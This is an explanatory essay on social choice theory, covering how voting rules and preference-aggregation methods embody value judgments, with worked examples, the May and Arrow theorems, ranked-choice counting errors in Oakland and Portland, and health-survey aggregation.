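# Value judgments in methods of collective choice, and whether stating them makes decisions open to audit

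## What an aggregation method is, and what it means to state one

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' opinions into a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits two 18th-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, with pioneering the subject through rival proposals for counting votes, and the economist Kenneth Arrow with giving it its modern form in the 20th century. Elections are the standard case, but juries, expert panels and hiring committees face the same problem. Each needs an aggregation method, a fixed procedure that turns individual ballots, rankings or scores into one collective result. A method that takes ballots is usually called a voting rule.

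### One set of ballots, five winners

Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, a teaching page from York College in New York, put an election before students and asked them who should win it. Fifty-five voters have ranked five options, a to e, from best to worst:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 18 | a, d, e, c, b |
| 12 | b, e, d, c, a |
| 10 | c, b, e, d, a |
| 9 | d, c, e, b, a |
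| 4 | e, b, d, c, a |
| 2 | e, c, d, b, a |

Theorists call a full set of ballots like this a profile. It is what a method takes as its input.

Plurality counts only first choices, and the option with the most wins. Option a is the first choice of 18 voters, b of 12, c of 10, d of 9 and e of 6, so a wins even though the other 37 voters all rank it last.

A two-round runoff, which France uses to elect its president, holds a second vote between the two options with the most first places, unless one already has a majority. Here a and b go through. Everyone who ranked a last prefers b, and b wins by 37 to 18.

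Successive elimination, also called the Hare rule, instant runoff or ranked-choice voting, removes one option at a time. As long as no option has a majority of first places, the option with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots goes to the next remaining option on that ballot. Here e drops out first, and four of its ballots go to b and two to c. The tally is then a 18, b 16, c 12, d 9. Next d drops out, and its nine ballots go to c, which then has 21. Now b has the fewest and drops out. All 16 of its ballots rank c above a, so c wins by 37 to 18.

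The Borda count gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, then adds up the points. With five options, a first place is worth four points and a last place none. *Making Voting Equitable* (Malkevitch, 2022) sets out the totals ballot by ballot: d 136, e 134, c 107, b 101 and a 72. Option d wins, though it had the fourth-highest number of first places.

The remaining option, e, has the fewest first places but beats every rival one to one: a by 37 to 18, c by 36 to 19, b by 33 to 22 and d by 28 to 27. An option that wins all its one-to-one majority contests is a Condorcet winner. Some profiles have none, because majorities can form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

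The narrowest of these disagreements is between Condorcet's test, which picks e, and the Borda count, which picks d. Condorcet's test considers only who won each contest, while the Borda count also reflects the size of the win. d beats c by 43 to 12, which more than makes up for its one-vote loss to e and for beating b by less than e does. Had a single voter from the group of 12 swapped d and e, d would have won on both tests.

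All five methods used the same ballots, and the counts were correct. *Voting and Elections*, an American Mathematical Society column built on the same example, contrasts the result with the common picture of elections, in which the winner follows naturally from what voters want. It adds that each of the five methods has an appealing explanation. The example is a classroom profile, so it doesn't show how often methods disagree on real ballots.

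### What a statement of the method has to contain

Formally, a method is a function from profiles to results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a function only pairs inputs with outputs, so different sets of instructions can produce the same function. This matters to anyone who wants methods to be open. For example, the Borda count can be computed by awarding points by rank, as above, or by adding up the votes an option receives across its one-to-one contests. For d, the second calculation is 37 + 29 + 43 + 27, again 136. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives both recipes. Although both correctly describe the same method, someone who reads only the points version may see it as a way of rewarding high placement, while someone who reads only the contests version may see it as a close relative of Condorcet's test.

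The instructions must also cover irregular ballots, such as those on which a voter skips a ranking or gives two candidates the same one. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, found that the rules for such ballots can determine the winner. In a 2021 council race in Portland, Maine, the software reported an exact tie in the final round, with 8,529 votes each for Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez, and Rodriguez won after a hand recount. When a ballot gives two candidates the same ranking, Portland ignores that ranking and all later ones, while Minneapolis skips to the next ranking. Under the Minneapolis rule, the software would have put Mazer ahead by 8,552 to 8,539. Both cities use ranked-choice voting, so the name alone is far from a full statement of the method.

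A group makes two decisions before it counts any votes. The first, standing, is whose views count. In Malkevitch's example of a school club choosing its lunch, the club has to decide whether guests vote along with members. The second, measurement, is how to elicit and record each view. Two people may rank three options in the same order but divide 100 points among them very differently, and a ranked ballot does not record that difference.

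Disclosure can also mean more than one thing, since an organisation can publish its method, its inputs or its reasons without publishing the other two. For example, an election office may release every ballot without defending its voting rule, and a prize committee may defend its rule at length but keep the ballots sealed.

### What "value-laden" means

Even when only three voters choose between two options and the result can be a tie, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible methods, most of them absurd. To choose among them in a principled way, theorists state axioms, which in this field are precisely stated properties that a method may have or lack, rather than self-evident truths. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if two voters exchange ballots. Neutrality requires that a method treat the options equally. Axioms can also conflict. The most famous example is Arrow's theorem, which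 shows that no method for ranking three or more options satisfies five plausible axioms together.

A choice of method is value-laden if facts and logic alone do not settle it, because the choice favours some ethical or political aims over others. Such a choice can still be defended with reasons, so it is not just a matter of taste. For example, a rule that lets a jury convict only on a two-thirds majority violates neutrality, since a guilty verdict needs more votes than an acquittal. The presumption of innocence is a well-known justification for this violation, and anyone who rejected the rule would need to respond to that justification.

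Specialists argue about voting rules in this way. Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, reports on a workshop in Normandy where 22 of them voted on the best rule for electing a town's mayor, and many later wrote down their reasons. Dan Felsenthal approved only methods that elect the Condorcet winner when one exists, on the principle that the majority's opinion should prevail. Laslier rejects that principle. If 49% of a population strongly prefer A and 51% slightly prefer B, he thinks A is the better collective choice. Florenz Plassmann argued that in such cases a minority that cares so much should be able to persuade some of the nearly indifferent voters before the vote, and that if it cannot, the difference in feeling was probably smaller than it looked.

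Plassmann's reply is a moral argument with an empirical premise, which may well be false of minorities that nobody listens to. Nicolaus Tideman wanted a rule that resists strategic voting and tends to find the option with the greatest total benefit, and he thought statistical work could measure both. But the statistics become relevant only after someone has decided to judge rules by those two criteria. The participants did agree about plurality, which none of the 22 approved, although Nicholas Miller remarked that it works perfectly well in most American general elections, where there are in effect only two candidates.

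### Three kinds of opacity

Sometimes nobody has stated the method. A chair who listens to an hour of discussion and then announces the sense of the meeting has given some views more weight than others, but may have no procedure to write down. Requiring publication achieves nothing until someone formulates a method to publish.

A secret method is a different problem, because someone knows it and withholds it. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, give a legitimate reason for doing so. Voters who know the rule can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and they may have less reason to try if they know only that the chair will use one of several reasonable rules. Holliday and Pacuit concede that such secrecy is perhaps implausible in a democratic election, but they think it workable for a hiring committee, since the chair can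 explain the result by naming the rule afterwards. They require the chair to fix the rule before seeing the votes. This condition matters because, with the 55 ballots, a chair free to choose afterwards could appoint any of the five candidates and cite a reputable method in support.

Some organisations publish methods that their members cannot follow, though how hard a method is to follow appears to depend on the readers as much as on the rule. Among Laslier's specialists, Antoinette Baujard wanted citizens to understand how the ballots produce the result and to be able to take part in the counting, so she ruled out successive elimination and the Borda count. Vincent Merlin, however, called successive elimination easy to explain. Plassmann's favourite was Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner if not, but he feared that two criteria might be one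 too many for some voters.

*How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* draws a related distinction for software that ranks and classifies people, separating opacity due to deliberate secrecy, to the public's lack of technical training, and to the difficulty and scale of machine learning itself. In the last two cases, the method is too hard to follow. The paper has no category for a method that nobody has stated, presumably because software, unlike a committee, cannot run without a definite procedure.

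### Three kinds of audit

An audit is a check by someone other than the decision-maker, and an election in Oakland, California, shows how much depends on what the auditor checks. In November 2022, voters there chose a school director by successive elimination from three candidates, Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. The county wrongly certified Resnick as the winner. Under the city's charter, as a FairVote author explained on Election Law Blog, a ballot with a blank or ineligible first choice should pass immediately to its next choice, but the registrar's office had set the counting software differently. By McCune's count, this left 235 ballots out of the first round, which put Hutchinson third with 8,112 votes to Manigo's 8,153. Hutchinson was eliminated, and Resnick beat Manigo. With those ballots restored, Hutchinson led Manigo by 8,227 to 8,190, Manigo was eliminated, and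 Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165.

An audit of the count checks whether the records match the ballots and whether the sums are right. Comparing Oakland's paper ballots with the machine's records would probably have revealed no error, since outsiders later identified the true winner from those records. According to Ballotpedia's *Tallying error in Oakland, Calif., led to inaccurate election results* (2023), FairVote and the California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition, two groups that favour ranked-choice voting, found the error. They did so by auditing whether the county had followed its stated method. They had the cast vote record, an anonymised file of every ballot, and could work out what the charter's rule required.

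An audit of values goes further and tests whether a method has the properties its backers claim. Suppose a city adopts successive elimination in the belief that a losing candidate cannot change the result and that extra support can never hurt. On Oakland's corrected ballots, both beliefs are false. Without Resnick, who lost, Manigo would win instead of Hutchinson. If 40 suitable ballots ranked Resnick one place lower, below Manigo, Resnick would win. There was also no Condorcet winner, because Hutchinson beats Resnick, Resnick beats Manigo, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. McCune stresses that such results are rare in real elections. Even a careful recount would not reveal them, and a city that learns of them must still decide how much they matter.

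### Seeing and changing

Transparency is the ability to see how a decision came about. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision or its method and have it changed. *Seeing without knowing* critiques transparency as an ideal and disputes the assumption that seeing a system brings understanding of it and power over it.

Oakland's voters knew about the mistake well before they could get it corrected. The registrar confirmed it within a week of hearing about it and announced it on 28 December 2022, but Resnick still took the oath on 9 January. The county had already certified the result, so Hutchinson had to go to court, as KALW's *Trial to decide OUSD board election* (2023) reported, and Resnick's lawyer disputed whether the registrar had the authority even to recount the votes. A judge declared Hutchinson the winner on 6 March, according to Ballotpedia's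 *Nick Resnick*, almost ten weeks after the county had told the public who had won.

Even then, the court was enforcing the existing method. Manigo's supporters could have shown from the same file that Manigo beat Hutchinson head to head, but this would have helped them only under a different rule, since Oakland used successive elimination. A right to contest a decision may not include a right to contest the method behind it. People can also have the power to overturn a decision without the right to see how it was made, as when a club's constitution lets any ten members force a fresh vote on a committee's choice but doesn't require the committee to explain it.

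Writers on collective choice disagree about two questions. The first is whether choosing a method is itself a value judgment. Some hold that every method contains value judgments, and others that facts or logic can single out the right method, at least for some decisions. Sceptics conclude from the existence of rival methods that the outcome is arbitrary, and still others would leave the choice of method to the people who must live under it. The second question is whether openly stating the method and its values makes a decision easier to check and challenge. Some believe it does, while critics think a group is sometimes better off leaving its method unstated.

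## The view that every method contains value judgments

Schneider (2021) writes that choosing a method of aggregation "always requires making value judgments". The article, *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, is about how health economists combine the public's opinions about illness. Some of the best support for this view comes from the simplest votes, those between two options, where majority rule can look like plain arithmetic.

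### Majority rule as four commitments

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that satisfies four conditions. Under this rule, the option with more votes wins, and equal votes produce a tie.

| Condition | What it requires | The value it expresses | A rule that breaks only this condition |
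|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every possible set of votes gives exactly one result | No opinion is out of bounds, and the group always gets an answer | In a tie, the group adopts both options |
| Anonymity | Exchanging two voters' ballots changes nothing | Voters are equals | One member's vote counts twice |
| Neutrality | Reversing every vote reverses the result | No option has a head start | One option needs a two-thirds majority |
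| Positive responsiveness | If an option is tied or ahead and a voter moves towards it, it wins | Every change of mind counts, and one vote can break a tie | Neither option wins without a unanimous vote |

The rules in the last column come from *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen 2009), slides on May's paper. Each rule violates one condition and satisfies the other three, so none of the four is redundant.

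The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the numbers are equal and x wins. If every voter switches sides, neutrality requires that y win, but the numbers are unchanged, so anonymity requires that x win again. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie. By positive responsiveness, one voter who moves towards x breaks the tie in favour of x, and further moves towards x leave x the winner. So x wins with any lead, and by neutrality so does y.

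Anyone who rejects majority rule has to reject at least one of the four conditions. A company that gives its shareholders one vote per share gives up anonymity, and a jury that needs a two-thirds majority to convict gives up neutrality. Both may have good reasons, but those reasons will be about who deserves influence or what deserves protection, and so will the reasons for insisting that voters or verdicts be treated equally.

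### Arrow's theorem and the choice of what to give up

May expected the result to extend to choices among more than two options, since a group could build its ranking from its decisions on each pair. Arrow objected that this works only if those decisions never form a cycle. As Hansen recounts, Arrow added that with more than two options, many methods, including plurality and the Borda count, satisfy the conditions that express May's four values.

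These are the five conditions that, by Arrow's own theorem, no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy together:

- Universal domain: the method accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the group's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- The weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how its members rank those two against each other.
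- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.

Anyone who adopts such a method therefore gives up at least one of the five, knowingly or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through the possibilities, each of which has a different drawback.

A group can give up universal domain if it expects its members' opinions to follow a single scale. When the options are tax rates, for example, each member may have a favourite rate and like other rates less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority contests then never form a cycle and that, with an odd number of voters, the median member's favourite wins. But the group is relying on a prediction about its members' opinions, and if that prediction is wrong, it has no guarantee of a result.

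Pairwise majority voting, which ranks each pair of options by majority, satisfies every condition except ordering, so a group that uses it must accept occasional cycles. Relaxing the ordering condition less than this doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if the group requires consistency in its strict preferences but not in its ties, the only remaining methods are oligarchies, in which some set of members decides whenever they all agree and each of them has a veto. That set can be the whole group, which gives everyone a veto.

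Without the weak Pareto principle, a group could adopt a fixed ranking that ignores its members altogether. Most familiar voting rules instead give up independence, and the Borda count shows what is at stake. The encyclopedia's example has 15 voters and four options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | z, x, y, w |
| 6 | x, z, w, y |
| 1 | y, x, z, w |

Option z has 37 Borda points and x has 36, so z wins. If the last voter had instead submitted the ranking x, y, w, z, the totals would be 37 for x and 36 for z, and x would win. The last voter ranks x above z on both ballots, so no voter's preference between x and z has changed. The winner changes only because that voter ranks y and w differently.

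A supporter of Condorcet's test will find this indefensible, because eight of the 15 voters put z first on both sets of ballots, so z beats every rival one to one. A supporter of the Borda count can answer that nobody ranks x below second place, while on the new ballots one voter ranks z last. The Borda count rewards broad acceptability, while a Condorcet method rewards majority support in each one-to-one comparison, however little the minority likes the winner. The ballots cannot settle which of these a group should want. A residents' association looking for a chair whom everyone can work with might reasonably want the first, while a legislature that thinks the majority is entitled to govern might want the second.

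Arrow's theorem has a narrower reach than some of its admirers suggest. Mulligan, in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, rejects the claim that it proves democracy inevitably unfair, partly because it doesn't apply to contests between two candidates. The theorem also doesn't establish how much it matters to give up a given condition. Giving up ordering does little harm in elections where cycles almost never occur. How often they occur is a factual question, but deciding how bad a cycle would be compared with a dictator, or with a result that depends on y and w, requires a value judgment.

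### What a method is allowed to know

The ballots above record only the order in which each person ranks the options. Excluding everything else is also a choice, as the economist Amartya Sen argued. Suppose that three people have to live under policy X or policy Y, and that numbers measure how well off each would be:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Median | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
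| Policy X | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 | 81 |
| Policy Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 125 |

The sum, the median and a majority vote (by two to one) favour X, while the minimum and the product favour Y. Adding the scores reflects the utilitarian aim of maximising total welfare. Taking the minimum reflects a concern for the worst-off, which the philosopher John Rawls made central to his theory of justice, although he applied it to basic goods such as income and liberties, not to welfare. The product falls between the two, because a very low score reduces it sharply but does not determine the result alone.

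The methods also rest on different assumptions about what the scores mean. Adding scores assumes that a point represents the same amount of welfare for each person. If person 3 uses a scale three times as stretched as everyone else's, and so reports 3 and 15 where the table has 1 and 5, the sums become 21 for X and 25 for Y, and Y wins instead of X. Using the minimum assumes that levels of welfare can be compared between people. If person 3's scores both rise by five, to 6 and 10, the minimum favours X instead of Y, while the sum still favours X by four. Multiplying scores gives the same winner even if each person's scale is stretched separately, but it requires a true zero. If two points are added to every score, the winner changes from Y to X, by 363 to 343.

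Majority vote avoids all these difficulties because it uses only each person's ranking of the two policies. For the same reason, it would still choose X even if Y gave person 3 a score of 500.

Arrow's theorem excludes comparisons of welfare between people. Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view he took from the economics of his day. Sen showed that measuring each person's welfare more finely does not remove the impossibility as long as these comparisons are excluded. If a group allows comparisons of welfare levels, or of gains and losses, some methods satisfy the counterparts of all five conditions, including ranking options by the minimum or the sum of people's welfare. On this reading, Arrow's result depends on a decision about which information to allow.

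Whether we can compare people's welfare depends on what welfare is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so even this decision is not purely factual. If welfare is pleasure, comparisons are hard to justify because each person feels only their own. If it is the satisfaction of desires, we could score each person's best option 1 and worst option 0, but then someone content with cheap food counts as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar. Comparing people's resources or abilities is easier, but a group that does so has taken a position on what people owe one another. The economist John Harsanyi tried to settle part of this by argument, with a theorem that derives a form of the sum from assumptions about rational choice.

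The choice between such aims can come down to a single number in a formula. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, consider towns where residents vote on how to spend public money, and ask how to combine the residents' values into one set. They measure the distance between a proposed compromise and each person's position, raise each distance to a power p, and choose the compromise with the smallest total. They call p = 1 utilitarian and an infinite p Rawlsian. Suppose two residents want a project to have a budget of 0 and a third wants 9. With p = 1 the compromise is 0, the median. With p = 2 it is 3, the mean. As p grows without limit, it approaches 4.5, halfway between the extremes. Abia Alonso and colleagues describe the choice of p as a "policy lever", and suggest an intermediate value where low turnout has left poorer residents under-represented. If a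 town leaves this choice to its software supplier, the supplier decides how much a minority should count.

### Decisions that come before the formula

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020, first published online in 2017) extends the argument beyond the formula. Some proposals would have AI systems act on the combined ethical views of society so that their designers need not impose their own. Seth Baum replies that society has no single combined view, because the result depends on decisions about whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

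Baum's example for standing is a self-driving car that learns to drive from the people inside it. They gain from going faster, while almost everyone else gains from lower energy use and less pollution, but only the occupants have a say. His example for measurement is an environmentalist who drives fast. A designer could record how she drives or ask her how she thinks she should drive, and the car would learn to drive fast from the first method and more slowly from the second. His example for aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. People who talked to it more often had more influence, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many others did not want. Giving each person an equal say might have produced a better-behaved chatbot.

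Some decisions about measurement are not moral ones. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ranged from −6% to infinity, and he thinks that differences in procedure explain much of the range. Some of those procedures may be inaccurate, and preferring an accurate instrument to a faulty one is hardly an ethical stance. The environmentalist is a harder case because the record of what she does and the record of what she endorses are both accurate, so the designer has to decide which one the car should follow.

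Baum also argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the process itself, because someone must decide who takes part before it can start. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, men cast the first votes to let women vote. Whether a group can legitimately vote on its own method is a separate dispute.

Health policy faces the same decisions without AI. To compare treatments, health economists score states of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is no better than being dead, then multiply the score by the number of years a patient spends in that state. The scores come from surveys of the general public, whose members disagree widely. In *An Approach to Reconciling Competing Ethical Principles in Aggregating Heterogeneous Health Preferences*, Dewitt, Davis and colleagues (2017) examined one such system, the Health Utilities Index. They concluded that each way of combining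 the scores embodies different ethical principles, but that by convention researchers use only the mean. They find that social choice theory can typically justify current practice, but object that the mean is only one of many defensible procedures, and propose asking the people affected which they prefer.

The choice between the mean and the median can make a large difference. In Schneider's example, 735 people valued a state of extreme pain or discomfort with no other health problems. The mean was 0.24 and the median 0.43. A treatment that gave someone in this state ten years of full health would be worth 7.6 healthy years by the mean, a third more than the 5.7 by the median. The mean is lower because a minority gave the state very low values, some of them below zero. 58% of respondents would have preferred a figure higher than the mean. Someone could defend the mean on the grounds that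 it rightly reflects how strongly that minority feels, or the median on the grounds that nobody should gain influence by holding an extreme opinion.

The median doesn't reliably follow the majority either. Schneider imagines three people who value two health states. The first person values them at 0.65 and 0.44, the second at 0.94 and 0.83, and the third at 0.34 and 0.98. Two of the three prefer the first state, but the second state has the higher median, 0.83 compared with 0.65.

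Road safety researchers met the same conflict in the 1980s, when they asked people in Britain how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death. Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017), in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences*, report that the answers to one question gave a mean value of £1.43 million for preventing a death and a median of £500,000. The original researchers saw that using the mean would let a minority with very high values impose its preference on an unwilling majority, and they suggested that efficiency might have to give way to democracy. Devlin and colleagues were surprised to find almost nothing else in the literature that treated the choice of average as an ethical question.

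Researchers also decide who has standing in these surveys, often under the name of data cleaning. The study that produced Schneider's figures dropped 399 participants, or 12%, because of missing answers. Dewitt, Hanmer and Davis (2015), in *Preference Aggregation in the Health Utilities Index Mark 2 and 3*, note that excluding people with "illogical" responses, such as preferring a state with less ability to function, also weakens the usual justification for the mean. Devlin and colleagues describe rules for excluding extreme answers as "a judgement about whose votes should count". That description seems right for people who understood the question and gave an unpopular answer, but less convincing for people who misread it. A researcher may be unable to distinguish the two groups using the data alone.

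Every such score also contains a hidden comparison of welfare between people. According to *What if 0 is not equal to 0*, researchers in this field largely disregard this problem, and deciding which properties the comparison should have is itself normative. The title refers to the assumption that zero on one person's scale means the same as zero on another's.

### Moving moral choices without removing them

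If every formula involves a moral choice, it is tempting to ask people what they think and let their answers settle it. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only moves the choice. (Kevin Baum, the first author, is not Seth Baum, whose argument the paper builds on.)

The running example is a social media platform deciding whether to remove the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The photograph shows a naked child and is also a historical document in the public domain. In one version, removing it has one consideration in its favour and leaving it up has two. If an action needs at least two favourable considerations to be acceptable, the platform must leave the picture up. If a single unfavourable consideration rules an action out, neither action is acceptable. The platform could instead poll people about the photograph,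 but then it has to decide whom to poll, how to record and weigh their answers, and which method to apply to them. These decisions also shape the outcome and need a justification.

Even the decision to aggregate opinions can be contentious. Baum and Slavkovik describe someone who considers nudity intrinsically wrong and wants a phone that blocks nude pictures. Combining millions of opinions into one standard for every phone would override that person on a matter that is arguably theirs alone. The point comes from Sen, who argued that some choices belong to individuals whatever the group prefers.

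Their claim that aggregation merely relocates moral choices is persuasive, because any procedure for combining views needs answers to those questions. They add that it "often" does so opaquely, by hiding the choices in ill-defined procedures or in what an AI system has learned from human feedback. Their argument is conceptual, so it does not show how common this is in practice. A procedure can also relocate a moral choice without hiding it, as when a town polls its residents under a published rule.

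### Does the argument cover every choice of method?

People who use majority rule don't necessarily value the four conditions that May's theorem ties to it. They may support it because it leaves the fewest people on the losing side, or because under favourable conditions it is the most likely to find the truth. Someone who uses the mean because everyone else does may have no reason of their own. This limits what an observer can infer about motives, but it doesn't refute the claim that every method contains value judgments, since a choice can favour some aims over others without anyone intending it to.

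Choosing a method can involve a value judgment even when there are only two options, though this case looks like a more serious exception. Arrow's theorem does not apply to two-option votes, and all five methods that disagreed about the 55 ballots reduce to majority rule, so choosing among them does not affect the result. But other methods are also plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who showed that when some people have more at stake than others, weighting each vote by how much the voter stands to gain or lose maximises total benefit. This rule gives up anonymity for the sake of welfare.

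Mulligan gives the example of a city that has $10 million for culture and whose residents are divided between renovating the libraries and founding a ballet company. Majority rule might select the libraries even though the ballet would bring its fans much more pleasure. An alderman proposes that the city choose whichever project would make its residents happier overall. If the residents agree, they have a shared goal, and one of the options is correct by that standard. If they don't, they have to decide whether equal votes or total happiness should take priority.

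A shared goal can remove most of the controversy from choosing a method. Mulligan describes three doctors who all want to save a patient but disagree about which of two treatments will work. Two junior doctors each choose correctly 70% of the time, and a specialist does so 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best method is to follow the specialist alone, which succeeds 85% of the time, against 84.7% for a majority vote. Mulligan thinks the junior doctors would have no legitimate complaint, because the patient's life matters more than their influence. That is still a value judgment, but hardly anyone would dispute it, and once the doctors accept it, they can calculate which method is best. When people agree this much on the aim, it is true but not very informative to say that their method contains value judgments.

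If every member of a group ranks the options in the same order, plurality, the runoff, successive elimination, the Borda count and Condorcet's test all produce the same winner. Seth Baum concedes that aggregation is irrelevant where measurement yields consensus, and Schneider calls the choice of method trivial where people's preferences are similar. Whether the choice of method affects the result therefore depends on the ballots.

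Even so, unanimity does not remove every value judgment. The occupants of Baum's self-driving car may all want to go faster, but they are unanimous only because nobody asked the people outside the car. Agreement can also rest on a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their beliefs cannot both be true, yet under a method that follows unanimous preferences, they would fight.

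Sen's best-known example sets agreement against personal freedom. Two people, Lewd and Prude, have a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. Both therefore prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd. But if each controls only his own reading, Lewd will read the book and Prude won't, which both like less. A method has to override either their agreement or someone's control over what he reads. Critics reply that Sen misdescribes what a right is, which is again a dispute about values.

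Groups also usually adopt a method before they see any ballots, when they cannot know that they will agree. A club that has elected its chair unanimously every year has still chosen between plurality and the Borda count. The choice will make no difference until the two methods first pick different people, and by then the members will know which of them each method favours.

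## The view that a method can be chosen on factual or logical grounds

The three doctors in Mulligan's example could calculate their best method because they all wanted to save the patient. Some theorists hope to extend this reasoning much further, defending particular methods on the grounds that they find the truth most often, that rational choice requires them, that they are mathematically superior, or that they give the most stable results. If any of these arguments succeeds, statisticians or mathematicians can choose the method, and the group has no ethical choice to make.

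### Finding the right answer

In a 1785 essay, Condorcet treated votes as evidence. He assumed that one of two options is correct, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, and that voters make mistakes independently. According to his jury theorem, a majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), a total of 0.648. With 101 voters, the probability is about 0.98.

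The same reasoning also works from the votes back to the answer. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, imagines 100 such voters who divide 55 to 45 between a and b. This result is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if a is the better option as it is if b is. Favouring the hypothesis that makes the evidence most probable is called maximum likelihood estimation.

If some voters have better judgment than others, the best method gives each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right. In Young's example, two members of a five-member central bank committee have been right about inflation 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time, so each of the better two should have about 5.4 times as much voting power as each of the others. Those two then decide whenever they agree, and the other three decide when they don't. This gives up anonymity,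 but it is justified by the members' records rather than by a view about who deserves influence.

With three or more options, majorities can form a cycle. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that Condorcet had nevertheless proposed a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. Suppose 60 voters are judging which policy would reduce crime most per dollar: hiring police (a), longer sentences (b) or training for ex-convicts (c). They prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. For each possible ranking, we count the votes that agree with it on each pair:

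| Ranking | Votes that agree with it |
|---|---|
| b, c, a | 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 |
| a, b, c | 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 |
| b, a, c | 27 + 25 + 42 = 94 |
| c, a, b | 35 + 33 + 18 = 86 |
| c, b, a | 18 + 27 + 35 = 80 |
| a, c, b | 25 + 18 + 33 = 76 |

The 60 voters make 180 pairwise judgments in total. If each judgment is right with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of these votes under a ranking that agrees with s of the judgments is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)¹⁸⁰⁻ˢ. When p is above one half, this probability is greatest for the ranking that agrees with the most judgments, which is b, c, a.

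The Kemeny method chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. John Kemeny proposed it in 1959 as a way to find a compromise, because the same ranking has the fewest disagreements with the voters' own rankings. Young concludes that people who think voting is a search for truth can sometimes support the same method as people who think it is a search for a fair compromise.

This result depends on several prior choices, including how bad to consider each kind of mistake. If 12 jurors are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority reaches the correct verdict with probability 0.665, counting a tied jury as a failure. If the jury convicts only when it is unanimous, Young puts the probability only slightly above one half. Yet he accepts that unanimity is the right rule if convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. Looking for the method that is right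 most often means treating the two mistakes as equally serious.

Another choice is whether to look for the best ranking or the best option. Condorcet devised this example with 81 voters as an objection to the Borda count:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | Peter, Paul, Jack |
| 1 | Peter, Jack, Paul |
| 29 | Paul, Peter, Jack |
| 10 | Paul, Jack, Peter |
| 10 | Jack, Peter, Paul |
| 1 | Jack, Paul, Peter |

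Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so Peter is the Condorcet winner, and the Kemeny ranking is Peter, Paul, Jack. But Paul wins the Borda count with 109 points to Peter's 101. Condorcet thought this absurd, but Young found that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of which single option is best, as it does here if the voters' judgment is poor. Suppose all six rankings are equally likely before the vote. If voters judge each pair correctly 60% of the time, Peter is about one and a half times as likely as Paul to be the best candidate. If they are right only 51% of the time, Paul is slightly more likely to be the best. A group that wants to appoint the best candidate therefore needs to know how good its members' judgment is, and it may have no way to find out.

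The statistician also has to choose a noise model, which describes how voters make mistakes. In Condorcet's model, voters judge each pair of options separately. In the Plackett-Luce model, a voter fills the places on the ballot from the top, and better options are more likely to be picked next. Maximum likelihood leads to a different voting method under each model. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, note that many voting rules with attractive properties are not the maximum likelihood answer under any noise model, so this approach excludes them. Data can help to choose between models, but they cannot make voters independent or competent. If all voters copy the same neighbour, their votes provide no more evidence than a single vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if voters are wrong more often than not, the chance that the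 majority is right falls towards zero as the group grows.

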